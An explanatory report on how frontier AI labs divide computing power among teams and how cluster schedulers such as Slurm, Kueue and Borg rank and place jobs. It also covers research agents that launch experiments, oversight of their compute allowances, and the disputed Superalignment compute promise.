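# AI research agents and the allocation of computing power inside AI labs

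## What a research cluster is and how an experiment gets onto it

A research cluster is a large set of networked computers with AI chips that many people share. Frontier labs, the companies at the front of AI development, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They train their models on these clusters and also use them for the small tests that come before, which far outnumber the training runs. Their researchers can think of more tests than the chips can run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its own research staff work, lists compute (the capacity to run calculations, in practice chip time) among the factors that limit progress. OpenAI thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

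Labs therefore ration their chips. People set budgets and priority rules, and software manages the queue of programs waiting to run. For most of the field's history, human researchers wrote those programs and could write only so many in a day. Now AI models also write code, launch runs and read the results, and their programs compete for the same chips.

### Machines, jobs and GPU-hours

Labs publish little about the inside of their clusters, but universities run much smaller ones on broadly similar lines and put the instructions online. *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, a handbook page from the Kempner Institute, an AI institute at Harvard University, describes two kinds of computer. Users connect to a login node, which does no heavy work, and from there request time on the compute nodes. The request is a short command that states which pool of machines the user wants, how many processors,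 how much memory and for how long. For some pools it also names an account, which is the budget line to be charged. The handbook's example is a modest request for four processor cores and 16 gigabytes of memory for two hours.

A job is a program that someone submits to a cluster with a request of this kind. When the time limit runs out, the job ends, even if it hasn't finished. An interactive job gives the user a live session to type in. A batch job runs a prepared script with nobody at the keyboard. Long training runs are normally batch jobs. The scheduler is the software that decides which waiting job starts, when, and on which machines.

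The usual unit of computing use is the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip in use for one hour. GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the type of chip most labs rely on, but hours on Google's TPUs are counted the same way. Sixty-four chips running for twelve hours use 768 GPU-hours, as does a single chip running for 32 days. The unit is convenient but rough, because a new chip can do much more calculation in an hour than an old one. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company log all its compute in GPU-hours so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. Each entry would show who ran the workload, on which type of chip and for what purpose. In their made-up sample log, one user's training script accounts for 96,000 GPU-hours, and an appendix explains how to add up hours from different chips.

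A GPU-hour is cheap. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for Nvidia's H800 chip, so 768 GPU-hours would cost roughly $1,150 to $2,300.

### One experiment from idea to result

An experiment is one or more jobs that someone runs to answer a research question. Suppose a researcher wants to test a different learning rate schedule. The learning rate sets how much training adjusts a model's weights, its internal numbers, after each batch of data, and a schedule changes that rate during the run. A common schedule raises the rate quickly at the start and then lowers it slowly. The researcher suspects that keeping the rate high for longer and cutting it sharply near the end would leave the model with fewer errors for the same compute.

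The researcher has four other ideas on the list but chooses this one because it is easy to test. The researcher will compare a new run with one from last month that used the old schedule. The new run will use the same small model, data and number of chips, so that only the schedule differs. The test succeeds if the new run has a lower error on text that the model did not see in training.

The researcher spends an hour changing the code. A five-minute trial on one chip exposes a typo that would have crashed the full run. The researcher then submits the job under the team's account, requesting 64 chips for 12 hours.

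The job waits for a while because other jobs are using the chips. It needs all 64 at once, so it can't start when only 40 are free. It starts at two in the morning. By breakfast the error curve looks healthy, and early in the afternoon the job ends with an error slightly below that of last month's run.

A difference this small could be luck, because training starts from random numbers. The researcher can repeat both runs from other random starting points, try the schedule on a model ten times the size, or give up on it. The first two options mean more jobs and more waiting. In the meantime, the researcher sends the rest of the team a chart and a paragraph about the result.

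Denain and Wu point out that waiting between runs, failed jobs and debugging leave chips idle during experiments, so a lab probably gets less computation per dollar from experiments than from final training.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a standard vocabulary for these steps. Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. Epoch AI wanted a similar but much more detailed breakdown of AI research alone. It sorted the work into six phases, and the invented experiment passes through all of them.

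| Phase | What it covers at a lab | In the learning-rate experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing this idea over four others |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning the comparison with last month's run |
| Build | Code and datasets | Changing the code and writing the job script |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Submitting the job and watching the error curve |
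| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Comparing the two errors and allowing for luck |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Sending the chart to the team |

The phases form a loop, because choosing whether to repeat, enlarge or drop the test is another "decide" step. Waiting in the queue isn't counted as a phase, although it can easily last longer than the run.

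The six phases are divided into more than sixty tasks. "Run", for instance, includes monitoring training runs and fixing them when something goes wrong, keeping the hardware busy and quick to recover, and keeping the models that customers use stable. Epoch AI compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming. It presents the list as a first attempt and acknowledges that future AI systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current human work. The list is still the best shared set of terms available, and OpenAI already uses it to classify what its agents do.

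### From a small trial to a final training run

The learning-rate test only provides information about a schedule. A final training run is much larger and produces a model that the company intends to release.

Denain and Wu's method gives a rough estimate of the difference. It multiplies the GPU-hours by 3,600 to convert them to seconds, then by the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak that training achieves. An H800 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and Denain and Wu assume that pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) achieves 15 to 35% of that. On these figures, 768 GPU-hours amount to between 4 × 10²⁰ and 10 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶, between half a million and 1.2 million times as many. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year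 since 2020, so newer runs of undisclosed size are probably larger still.

The timescale also differs. Epoch AI estimates that training times for frontier language models have grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. On that trend, they will reach nine months around 2027, after which longer runs stop making economic sense. Labs don't repeat a nine-month run to check whether a small gain was due to chance.

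A schedule that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test a promising idea at increasing sizes. OpenAI says its researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour along the way, and work the successful improvements into a core training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process. The tests also use a lot of chips. At the three companies that Denain and Wu examined, final training runs accounted for only a minority of spending on research compute.

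### What a research agent can take over

A research agent is an AI model that works in a loop with tools, writing code, launching jobs, reading results and choosing the next step. A chatbot that only suggests a few lines of code for a person to paste in is not a research agent. OpenAI uses "research intern" to mean a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and says it had one by September 2026. Once someone has specified the learning-rate test, it easily fits that description of a task.

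*DAGLoop* (2026), an agent system for designing and testing machine-learning methods, shows one way the handover can work. The system asks the user about aims and constraints, searches the literature and proposes a method, and the user confirms the direction. The resulting task consists of a description, a working baseline, an environment for experiments and a research budget. For the invented experiment, the baseline would be last month's run and the budget would be 768 GPU-hours or some multiple of that. The system then builds, tests and revises candidates. Each complete candidate gets a single score, with higher being better, so a quantity that should fall, such as error, counts with its sign reversed. A single score cannot show which part of a candidate helped, so *DAGLoop* adds targeted comparisons between the parts, much as a careful human researcher would.

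How much an agent can do on its own depends on the phase of the work. In the report on *ZGCM-1* (2026), an open model for mathematics and search, core contributors rated AI's autonomy in their own work on a scale of one to five. They rated experimentation at four, meaning that AI plans, executes and repeats the work within aims and limits set by people, and the design of learning algorithms at two, meaning that AI follows a procedure people specify. By these ratings, an agent could run the test of a learning-rate schedule almost unaided, but a person would still have to think of it, because the schedule is part of learning-algorithm design. These are one team's impressions of its own project, though Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported similar unevenness at OpenAI, where agents did well at checking training runs but failed three quarters of complex coding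 tasks for inference (running a trained model).

Agents sometimes design experiments as well as run them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which a group of agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents therefore handled the "design", "build" and "run" steps, while people kept the "decide" step. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, a common problem in moving from a small trial to a large run.

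Agents use compute to run their underlying models as well as their experiments. On the Harvard cluster, an agent itself needs only ordinary processors and memory because its model runs on the provider's machines, and the Kempner Institute tells users to request a GPU only when the agent will run GPU code. A frontier lab is both the provider and the user, so both uses draw on its own supply of chips. Dean and Larsen's sample log accordingly has separate categories for internal inference and R&D.

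### Four decisions

The learning-rate test might never produce a result for several reasons. The team may have run out of compute, or nobody may have proposed the test. The job may have sat in the queue behind others until the question no longer mattered, or someone may have stopped it partway through. These cases look alike from outside, but each results from a different decision, and different people or systems may be responsible for each.

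A team's compute budget comes before any particular experiment and limits all of them. Choosing which experiments to propose takes research judgement, because a person or an agent has to think, for example, that one learning-rate schedule is more promising than the alternatives. The scheduler usually picks which job starts next by applying rules that people wrote earlier. Those rules cover things like chips, hours and priority, but not the quality of the idea. Stopping a running job can be routine, as when a more urgent job needs the chips, or it can require a judgement that the run is broken or dangerous.

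Someone who controls one of these decisions does not necessarily control the others. A lab could truthfully say that its managers set every team's budget, even if agents chose every experiment within it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separates direction-setting, which covers research questions and the experiments to answer them, from authorization, which covers consequential approvals such as a costly training run or a shutdown. This distinction is useful, but it omits the order of the queue, which can delay an experiment for days even if nobody has refused it.

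Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to disclose how much compute agents may allocate at their own discretion. An agent with 768 GPU-hours to use as it chooses can run the learning-rate test without asking anyone, while an agent with no allowance needs a person's consent each time. The Kempner Institute tells its users that an agent should not submit unbounded jobs or start long-running processes without the user's review. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats the share of research that AI performs, the quality of oversight and the allocation of compute as three separate measurements.

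OpenAI states that people there still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale or pause. This is much harder to picture when one researcher has a dozen agents submitting jobs through the night than when the researcher submits a few jobs a day and can follow each experiment from idea to result. Once most submissions come from machines, who decides how much compute each team gets, which experiments go forward, which job starts next and whether it runs to the end?

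## How labs divide compute among teams

Before any job reaches the queue, executives decide how much compute each team gets. The imaginary researcher with the learning-rate schedule could request 64 chips only because executives had set some chips aside for research rather than for customers, and had given the researcher's team a share of them. The scheduler later enforces that share as a quota, a cap on how much compute a team may hold or use up.

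Labs rarely say in public how they divide compute among teams. Most of what outsiders know comes from interviews with a few executives, one news investigation that relied on anonymous sources, and estimates based on leaked or published financial figures. The estimates concern amounts of compute, which an executive can leave out while describing the procedure accurately.

### Who decides at OpenAI

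Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2025 that the company's top executives split compute between research and products, and that the chief scientist and the head of research then divide the research share. He said that when a new project needs chips, a small team looks for projects that are winding down and moves their chips to the new one.

A research project at OpenAI can therefore get too little compute either because the research leaders prefer another project or because the executives above them gave more compute to products before the research leaders divided the rest.

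The timetable comes from reporting rather than from the company. Half a dozen people familiar with one of OpenAI's safety teams told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning GPU capacity beyond their budget, and senior executives could refuse. This broadly fits Brockman's account, but it describes 2023 and early 2024, and OpenAI may have changed the timetable since.

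Much larger chip orders haven't ended the arguments over compute. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman told Kim in 2026 that OpenAI had been short of compute for many years, that every team had people whose productivity depended directly on how much compute they had, and that allocation caused the company's most intense internal conversations. Brockman had an obvious reason to stress the shortage, because Kim had asked about OpenAI's heavy spending on compute. But Kahn's sources had described the same struggle from the losing side two years earlier.

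Executives can also settle a dispute over resources by closing a line of work. Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a 2026 interview, reports that OpenAI has abandoned video generation and is concentrating on its text models. In an interview that Versolexis transcribed, Brockman explained that OpenAI's Sora video models belong to a different branch of technology from its GPT reasoning models, and that pursuing both was very hard. Sora research continues for robotics, but a researcher with a promising idea for a consumer video product would now get no compute for it, even if the queue were short.

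### Anthropic's minimum for model development

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, discussed the company's compute in a 2026 podcast. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a third-party summary with quotations, lists three uses that compete for the company's chips: developing models, speeding up employees' own work, and serving customers. Anthropic built software that lets it move chips between these uses, even though the chips come from three suppliers. Rao spends 30 to 40% of the working week on compute.

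Rao said Anthropic will not let compute for model development fall below a certain level, even if this makes customers harder to serve. Above that level, the split is flexible. The company buys enough compute for the top of its range of growth forecasts, then reallocates when demand turns out lower.

The minimum protects research as a whole from customer demand, but it doesn't protect any one research team from the others. Rao gives no figure for it in the summary. Podcast Digest also interprets customers' usage limits as Rao deliberately favouring researchers over customers, which may be right but is the summary's own inference.

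Rao also estimated that Anthropic could earn billions of dollars more from customers if its employees stopped using its models and freed up that compute. The company keeps the compute for internal use because Rao thinks faster research and better evaluations are worth more. Every research agent started at Anthropic therefore uses compute that could have been sold to customers, even before it launches an experiment.

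### Where OpenAI's compute money went

The interviews show who divides the compute, but outsiders have to infer the resulting split from spending. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on R&D and $1.8 billion on inference, mainly for users of its products.

The figures come from press reports about documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter of that year were projections. The reports put training at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If it had assumed three years, the R&D total would have been $6 billion. Epoch AI adds training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how the company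 separates them.

Final training runs accounted for less than half of the $5 billion, according to Epoch AI's estimates for individual models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The lowest values give a cost of about $130 million. The highest give 396 million chip-hours and just under $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total. Other models of that period, such as GPT-4o, add to this cost but leave most of the money for research and experiments. Teams like the one with the learning-rate test compete for that money.

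By 2025 the balance had shifted towards products. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute that year was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the R&D part at about $8 billion, out of a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Research fell from nearly three quarters of compute spending to about half, even though research spending grew by some 60%. A research team could easily have had more chips in 2025 than the year before, even as research's share of compute shrank.

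Half of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 equaled roughly 900,000 H100s. If all those chips were busy, they could run the learning-rate test about 28,000 times a day. Researchers still ran short, because many experiments are far larger than that test and the same pool must also supply the final training runs. Brockman has testified that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. The top executives again decide how much of that goes to research.

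### Labs inside larger companies

Anthropic's cloud bill in 2025 was reportedly $6.8 billion, most of it for research and training, according to Epoch AI. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are harder to assess because each shares chips with a parent company that has other uses for them.

Epoch AI estimates each lab's computing power at the end of 2025 in H100 equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed relative to an H100. The estimates include all the chips a lab uses, both for research and for customers.

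| Lab | Estimate, in millions of H100 equivalents | 90% range | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Electrical power that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | An OpenAI memo to investors about its rival |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
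| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX's statements and satellite images |

The DeepMind estimate uses only one remark from Google, its chief financial officer's statement that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025. DeepMind accounts for part of each half, because the cloud business includes companies that pay to use its Gemini models, and the non-cloud half also runs services like advertising and search. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind accounted for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, which gives 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57, or 46% of the total. The plausible range is 32 to 67%.

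SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that about 40% of Google's compute went to DeepMind training alone. Epoch AI points out that this is hard to reconcile with Google's statement, because adding the chips that serve Gemini to consumers would leave little for Google's other internal uses.

Meta's lab competes for compute with the company's recommender systems, the lucrative models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. In early 2025 Meta said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, which includes these systems. Later that year it turned sharply towards frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) recounts how Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, courted researchers with enormous pay and the promise of industry-leading compute.

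Zuckerberg also promised the lab by far the most compute per researcher. Nobody can check this without knowing whom Meta counts as a researcher and whether full-sized training runs are included. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share of Meta's chips at 33 to 81%, based on an assumption it calls "vibe-sy". That range is too wide to tell whether the lab or the recommender systems had the larger share.

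SpaceX has rented chips to rivals of its own AI lab, SpaceXAI. In May 2026 it agreed to let Anthropic use all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of SpaceX's 1.4 million H100 equivalents remained for SpaceXAI in the middle of the year. The Anthropic contract may have mattered more to SpaceXAI's researchers than any other allocation decision that year.

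All of these figures describe whole labs. They don't show how DeepMind's leaders, for example, divide compute between a Gemini team and a biology team, and a lab with plenty of chips can still have teams with very few.

### The promise to the Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company publicly promised this work 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. Less than a year later it disbanded the team, which then had about 25 members. Kahn's six sources said the team never received anything close to 20%.

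According to the sources, the team's regular quarterly allocation was far below the promised level, and executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute to make up some of the difference. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team did publish research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

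The promise was vague. According to one source, the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first with most of the compute in the fourth year. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI could have given the team very little in 2023 and 2024 without yet breaking the promise. That defence became much weaker once the company dissolved the team, because no team was left to receive the fourth year's share.

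The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, and the company then grew very fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. A fifth of the earlier total is about 21,000, or just over 1% of the later one. OpenAI may have counted chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would raise the figure, but a team that got everything promised could still have ended up with a very small part of the company's compute.

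Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote publicly when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". That supports the claim of a shortage, though it doesn't establish the percentage. The sources disagreed about timing. Five said access got worse after November 2023, when the team's other leader, Ilya Sutskever, voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and Altman returned within days. Another said the trouble had been there from the start.

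The sources said that Sutskever was the only team member with enough standing to argue successfully for the team's compute. If that is accurate, it seems to me the most informative detail in the story, because it means that having the right person to press for compute mattered more in the quarterly budget than a published commitment.

### Safety's share of research compute at Anthropic

OpenAI promised a share of compute in advance, whereas Anthropic measured the share after it was used. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that safety work had used about 6% of its R&D compute and about 12% of the compute used in AI-driven R&D during the week of 13 to 20 July. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company measures compute allocation because it shows where a developer is concentrating its effort and because compute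 is among the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify.

The two percentages have different denominators, and neither includes the chips that serve customers. If R&D took half of Anthropic's compute that week, for instance, safety research would have had about 3% of the total. Assuming that AI-driven R&D is a part of all R&D, it can't have used more than about half of the R&D compute, because 12% of any larger amount would exceed the 6% that went to safety overall.

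Anthropic's 6% compute figure for safety does not show how much of its research effort goes to safety. The company itself cautioned against reading it that way because safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Ten people who study the inside of an existing model may use fewer GPU-hours in a month than one large training experiment uses in a day. Safety's share of staff or money would probably be different. The figure also covers only one week, so a big training run that started or finished in that week could change the percentage considerably.

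Work with more than one purpose is harder to classify. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. A company could count that training under safety, under capabilities (the work of making models able to do more), or partly under each.

Dean and Larsen propose a strict rule for their public compute reports. A company would count compute as capabilities if the work improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety. The instruction-following job would then count entirely as capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that the definition has many edge cases, but they want to stop companies from hiding capabilities research under a safer-sounding label during a slowdown.

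The rule for counting mixed work can substantially change a lab's reported safety share, even when the research is the same. For example, a lab might use 100 units of compute for R&D: 6 on pure safety work, 10 on mixed work and 84 on pure capabilities work. It would report a safety share of 6% under Dean and Larsen's rule, 11% if it split the mixed work evenly, and 16% if it counted all the mixed work as safety. Anthropic's 6% is therefore comparable with another lab's figure only if both companies treated mixed work the same way.

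The share of compute a company reports for safety research also depends on whether it counts work outside research. In a hypothetical disclosure by Dean and Larsen, capabilities R&D takes 64% of all compute and R&D without capabilities benefits takes 4%. The latter is about 6% of R&D compute, close to Anthropic's figure. Another 4% of all compute goes to safeguard classifiers, the models that check for misuse, which Dean and Larsen list separately. A company that counted these classifiers as safety research would nearly double its reported share without running any new experiments.

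To make relabelling harder, Dean and Larsen want each company to publish its allocation regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to be chosen, so the sample would probably include any large training experiment under a safety label. An outside auditor would then check the report. Anthropic says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor measurements like this one. An auditor with such records from 2023 could have settled the argument over Superalignment by adding up the team's GPU-hours, provided OpenAI had first said what the 20% was a percentage of.

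## How a scheduler decides which job runs next

Executives may give a team a fifth of the research chips, but the scheduler chooses which of the team's jobs starts next. It checks whether the team is allowed to submit a job, ranks the job against the others in the queue, finds machines for it, sometimes stops it to make room for another, and counts the computing time it uses against the team's allocation.

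The main building blocks of cluster scheduling are public. In 2024, Meta's research clusters used Slurm, an open-source scheduler that came out of scientific supercomputing. OpenAI used Kubernetes, open-source software for running programs across many machines, and described its setup in 2021. An add-on called Kueue now gives Kubernetes job queues. Google wrote its own system, Borg, and published an account of it in 2015. The Google and OpenAI accounts are now dated, but the Slurm and Kueue manuals describe current software that anyone can install.

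### Checking the quota

Borg first checks each new job against the user's quota. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) defines quota as an amount of each resource, such as processor cores or memory, at a given priority for a given period, typically months. If a job's request exceeds the quota, Borg rejects the job immediately instead of queuing it.

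Google divided priorities into four bands: monitoring, production, batch and best effort. It limited production quota to the machines it had, so a production job within its quota could expect to run. High-priority quota cost teams more than low-priority quota, yet many teams still bought more than they needed to protect against future shortages. Google responded by overselling quota in the lower bands. Every user had infinite quota at priority zero, so anyone could submit a job of any size, but it might wait indefinitely for spare machines.

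People set these quotas outside Borg as part of planning how many machines to buy. Meta's clusters worked similarly. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) reports that each group of users had a maximum number of GPUs that depended on its project's allocation.

OpenAI's *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021) describes how the company enforced its allocations by labelling machines. A configuration file listed every research team with capacity in a cluster and the size of its allocation. A program read the file and put each team's label on the right number of machines, which kept other teams' jobs off them. When a researcher submitted a job, the program looked up the researcher's team and gave the job a pass to run on that team's machines. OpenAI built this because researchers were having trouble getting the capacity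 their teams had been allocated, and Kubernetes had no built-in features for sharing machines fairly between competing teams.

In a system like this, a budget meeting sets each team's share, which is then stored as a number in a file. Anyone with permission to edit the file can change that share without another meeting.

### Ranking the jobs in the queue

Slurm gives each waiting job a priority number, and jobs with higher numbers generally go first. SchedMD's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, a manual from the company that maintains Slurm, defines the number as a weighted sum. In a simplified form:

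priority = (age weight × age) + (fair-share weight × fair share) + (size weight × size) + (class weight × service class) + other terms

Each of these factors lies between 0 and 1, and administrators choose the weights. Age measures how long the job has waited, and by default it reaches 1 after seven days. Size depends on how many nodes or processors the job requests. By default it favours large jobs, but administrators can make it favour small ones. Administrators also define and rank the service classes, which Slurm calls quality of service, for example by placing "urgent" above "ordinary". Users can lower the priority of their own jobs, but only privileged users can raise it.

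A site sets its policy by choosing the weights. SchedMD gives the example of a site that wants fair share to count for 70% of a job's priority, size and age for 15% each, and service class for nothing. A lab that wanted its big training experiments to start quickly would put more weight on size, and researchers running small tests would wait longer.

Slurm first considers jobs that can preempt others, then jobs with an advance reservation, then jobs in higher-ranked pools of machines, and it compares priority numbers only among jobs that are level on all three. Iris, the scheduler of the open AI project Marin, uses a simpler version. Its *Priority Bands* sorts jobs into production, interactive and batch bands, and applies fairness between users only within a band. A production job therefore goes ahead of an interactive one even if the production job's owner has been using far more of the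 cluster.

### Fair share, with two teams

Fair share lowers the priority of teams that have recently used more than their allotted part. An older edition of the manual, Slurm's *Multifactor Priority Plugin*, gives the classic formula:

F = 2^(−U/S)

S is the fraction of the cluster allotted to the team, and U is the team's fraction of recent use. A team that has used exactly its share has U = S, so its factor F is 0.5. A team that has used nothing has a factor of 1, and the factor falls towards 0 the further a team goes over its share.

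Suppose team A has 60% of a cluster and team B has 40%, but team A has recently accounted for 80% of the use and team B for 20%. Team A's factor is 2^(−0.8/0.6), or about 0.40, and team B's is 2^(−0.2/0.4), or about 0.71. If the teams' next jobs are otherwise alike, team B's goes first.

If team B has nothing waiting, team A's job can start at once, however much computing time team A has already used. Fair share is therefore less strict than a quota, which can keep a job out of the queue even when machines are idle.

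Waiting can reverse the order only if administrators give age enough weight. One of SchedMD's sample configurations sets the fair-share weight at 10,000 and the age weight at 1,000, with age reaching its maximum after 14 days. Suppose team A's job has waited ten days when team B submits a new one, age rises at a steady rate, and U and S have not changed.

| Job | Fair-share points | Total with an age weight of 1,000 | Total with an age weight of 5,000 |
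|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, ten days in the queue | 3,969 | 4,683 | 7,540 |
| Team B, just submitted | 7,071 | 7,071 | 7,071 |

With the sample weights, team A's job would rank below every new job from team B no matter how long it waited, because age can add at most 1,000 points and the gap is 3,102. With an age weight of 5,000, team A's job would rank above new jobs from team B after a little less than nine days.

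In practice, U changes over time because Slurm, by default, halves the weight of past use every seven days. Suppose the 80% and 20% represent 80 and 20 units of use. In the following week, team A runs nothing and team B uses 50 units. Team A's total falls to 40, while team B's becomes 10 + 50 = 60. U is then 0.4 for team A and 0.6 for team B, the factors are about 0.63 and 0.35, and team A's next job goes first. If neither team had run anything, both totals would have halved and the order would have stayed the same.

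The half-life determines how long a large experiment lowers a team's priority. Kueue has a similar feature that favours queues that have used less, and administrators can set its half-life too. The sample configuration in Kueue's *Admission Fair Sharing* uses 168 hours (seven days), the same as Slurm's default, but Red Hat (2026), which sells a supported version of Kueue, sets a default of 30 minutes. Five hours after the learning-rate test ends, its use still has about 98% of its original weight under the seven-day half-life, but only about 0.1% under the 30-minute one.

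Kueue updates usage figures only at intervals, so a team with heavy past use could submit 100 jobs at once and have them all admitted before its recorded usage rose. To prevent this, Kueue adds a penalty to the team's usage as soon as it admits each job, so the later jobs in the batch rank lower.

### Sharing a team's record

Users on the same account share its usage record. In a worked example from the older Slurm manual, two users each hold a 5% share of a cluster through a common account. One has used 25% of the cluster and the other has never submitted a job. The second user's fair-share factor is only 0.125, because the first has used far more than the account's share. A user on a different account who has also never submitted a job gets 0.75.

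Since release 19.05, Slurm has used a different method by default. SchedMD's *Fair Tree Fairshare Algorithm* divides S by U, which gives 0.75 for team A and 2 for team B. It sorts the teams by this ratio, then sorts the users within each team the same way. A user's factor is their place in the final list, scaled so that the top user gets 1.

Both methods always rank two top-level teams in the same order, because both depend only on the ratio of use to share. They differ in how strictly Slurm applies that order to individuals. Suppose team B ranks ahead of team A, team A has six members and team B has four, and there are no ties. Team B's members get 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and no one in team A can get more than 0.6. A member of team A who hasn't run a job all month therefore ranks behind the heaviest user in team B.

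Fair Tree also ignores the size of the gap. Team A's members would get the same factors if their team had used 95% of the cluster instead of 80%. SchedMD therefore advises administrators who use Fair Tree to reconsider their other weights, since a fair-share weight that suited the old formula may be much too large.

### Finding machines

Once a job reached the top of the queue, Borg chose a machine for it in two steps. It first looked for machines that met the job's requirements and had enough capacity, counting both free capacity and capacity used by lower-priority work it could evict. It then scored those machines and picked one.

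Google tried several ways of scoring machines. Spreading work evenly left each machine with room for sudden increases in load, but made it harder to place a task that needed most of a machine. Filling machines as tightly as possible kept some of them empty for large tasks, but hurt programs whose owners had underestimated the resources they needed. Google settled on a hybrid that packed jobs about 3 to 5% more efficiently than tight filling. Verma and colleagues wrote about processors and memory for a mix of web services and batch work, so the exact gain may not carry over to AI training.

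For AI jobs, the harder problem is usually finding many free machines at once. The chips in a training run exchange results constantly, and none can do useful work until all of them are available. Under gang scheduling, the scheduler starts all parts of a job together or not at all.

OpenAI described how two large experiments can block each other. If both request a whole cluster, standard Kubernetes might start half of each. Each experiment then holds half the machines while it waits for the other half, and neither can begin. OpenAI tried several approaches that needed a custom scheduler, but these conflicted with the way Kubernetes placed ordinary jobs. By January 2021 it had settled on a plug-in called Coscheduling. OpenAI's largest jobs mostly took whole machines, so it rarely had to worry about packing jobs tightly, as Google's engineers had.

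OpenAI's clusters are surely very different now. The 2021 post covered clusters of up to 7,500 nodes, and Massri and Różacki (2025) report that Google's Kubernetes service supports 65,000 nodes and has run 130,000 in a test. But the deadlock doesn't depend on cluster size, and any scheduler for large training jobs has to prevent it.

### Filling the gaps

Gang scheduling leaves chips idle while a large job waits for the rest of its machines. If 40 of the 64 chips for the learning-rate test are free now and the other 24 will be free in three hours, the 40 stay idle until then, which wastes 120 GPU-hours.

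Backfill puts smaller jobs into such gaps. Under the rule in SchedMD's *Scheduling Configuration Guide*, a lower-priority job may start early if this does not delay the expected start of any higher-priority job. An eight-chip job with a two-hour limit can therefore start before the waiting test, but one with a four-hour limit can't, because it would still be holding chips that the test needs at the three-hour mark.

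Slurm estimates start times from the time limits that users request. A researcher who requests too little time loses the run when the limit arrives, so people reasonably tend to add a safety margin. But requesting 24 hours when 12 would do makes the job harder to fit into a gap and makes everyone else's expected start times less accurate.

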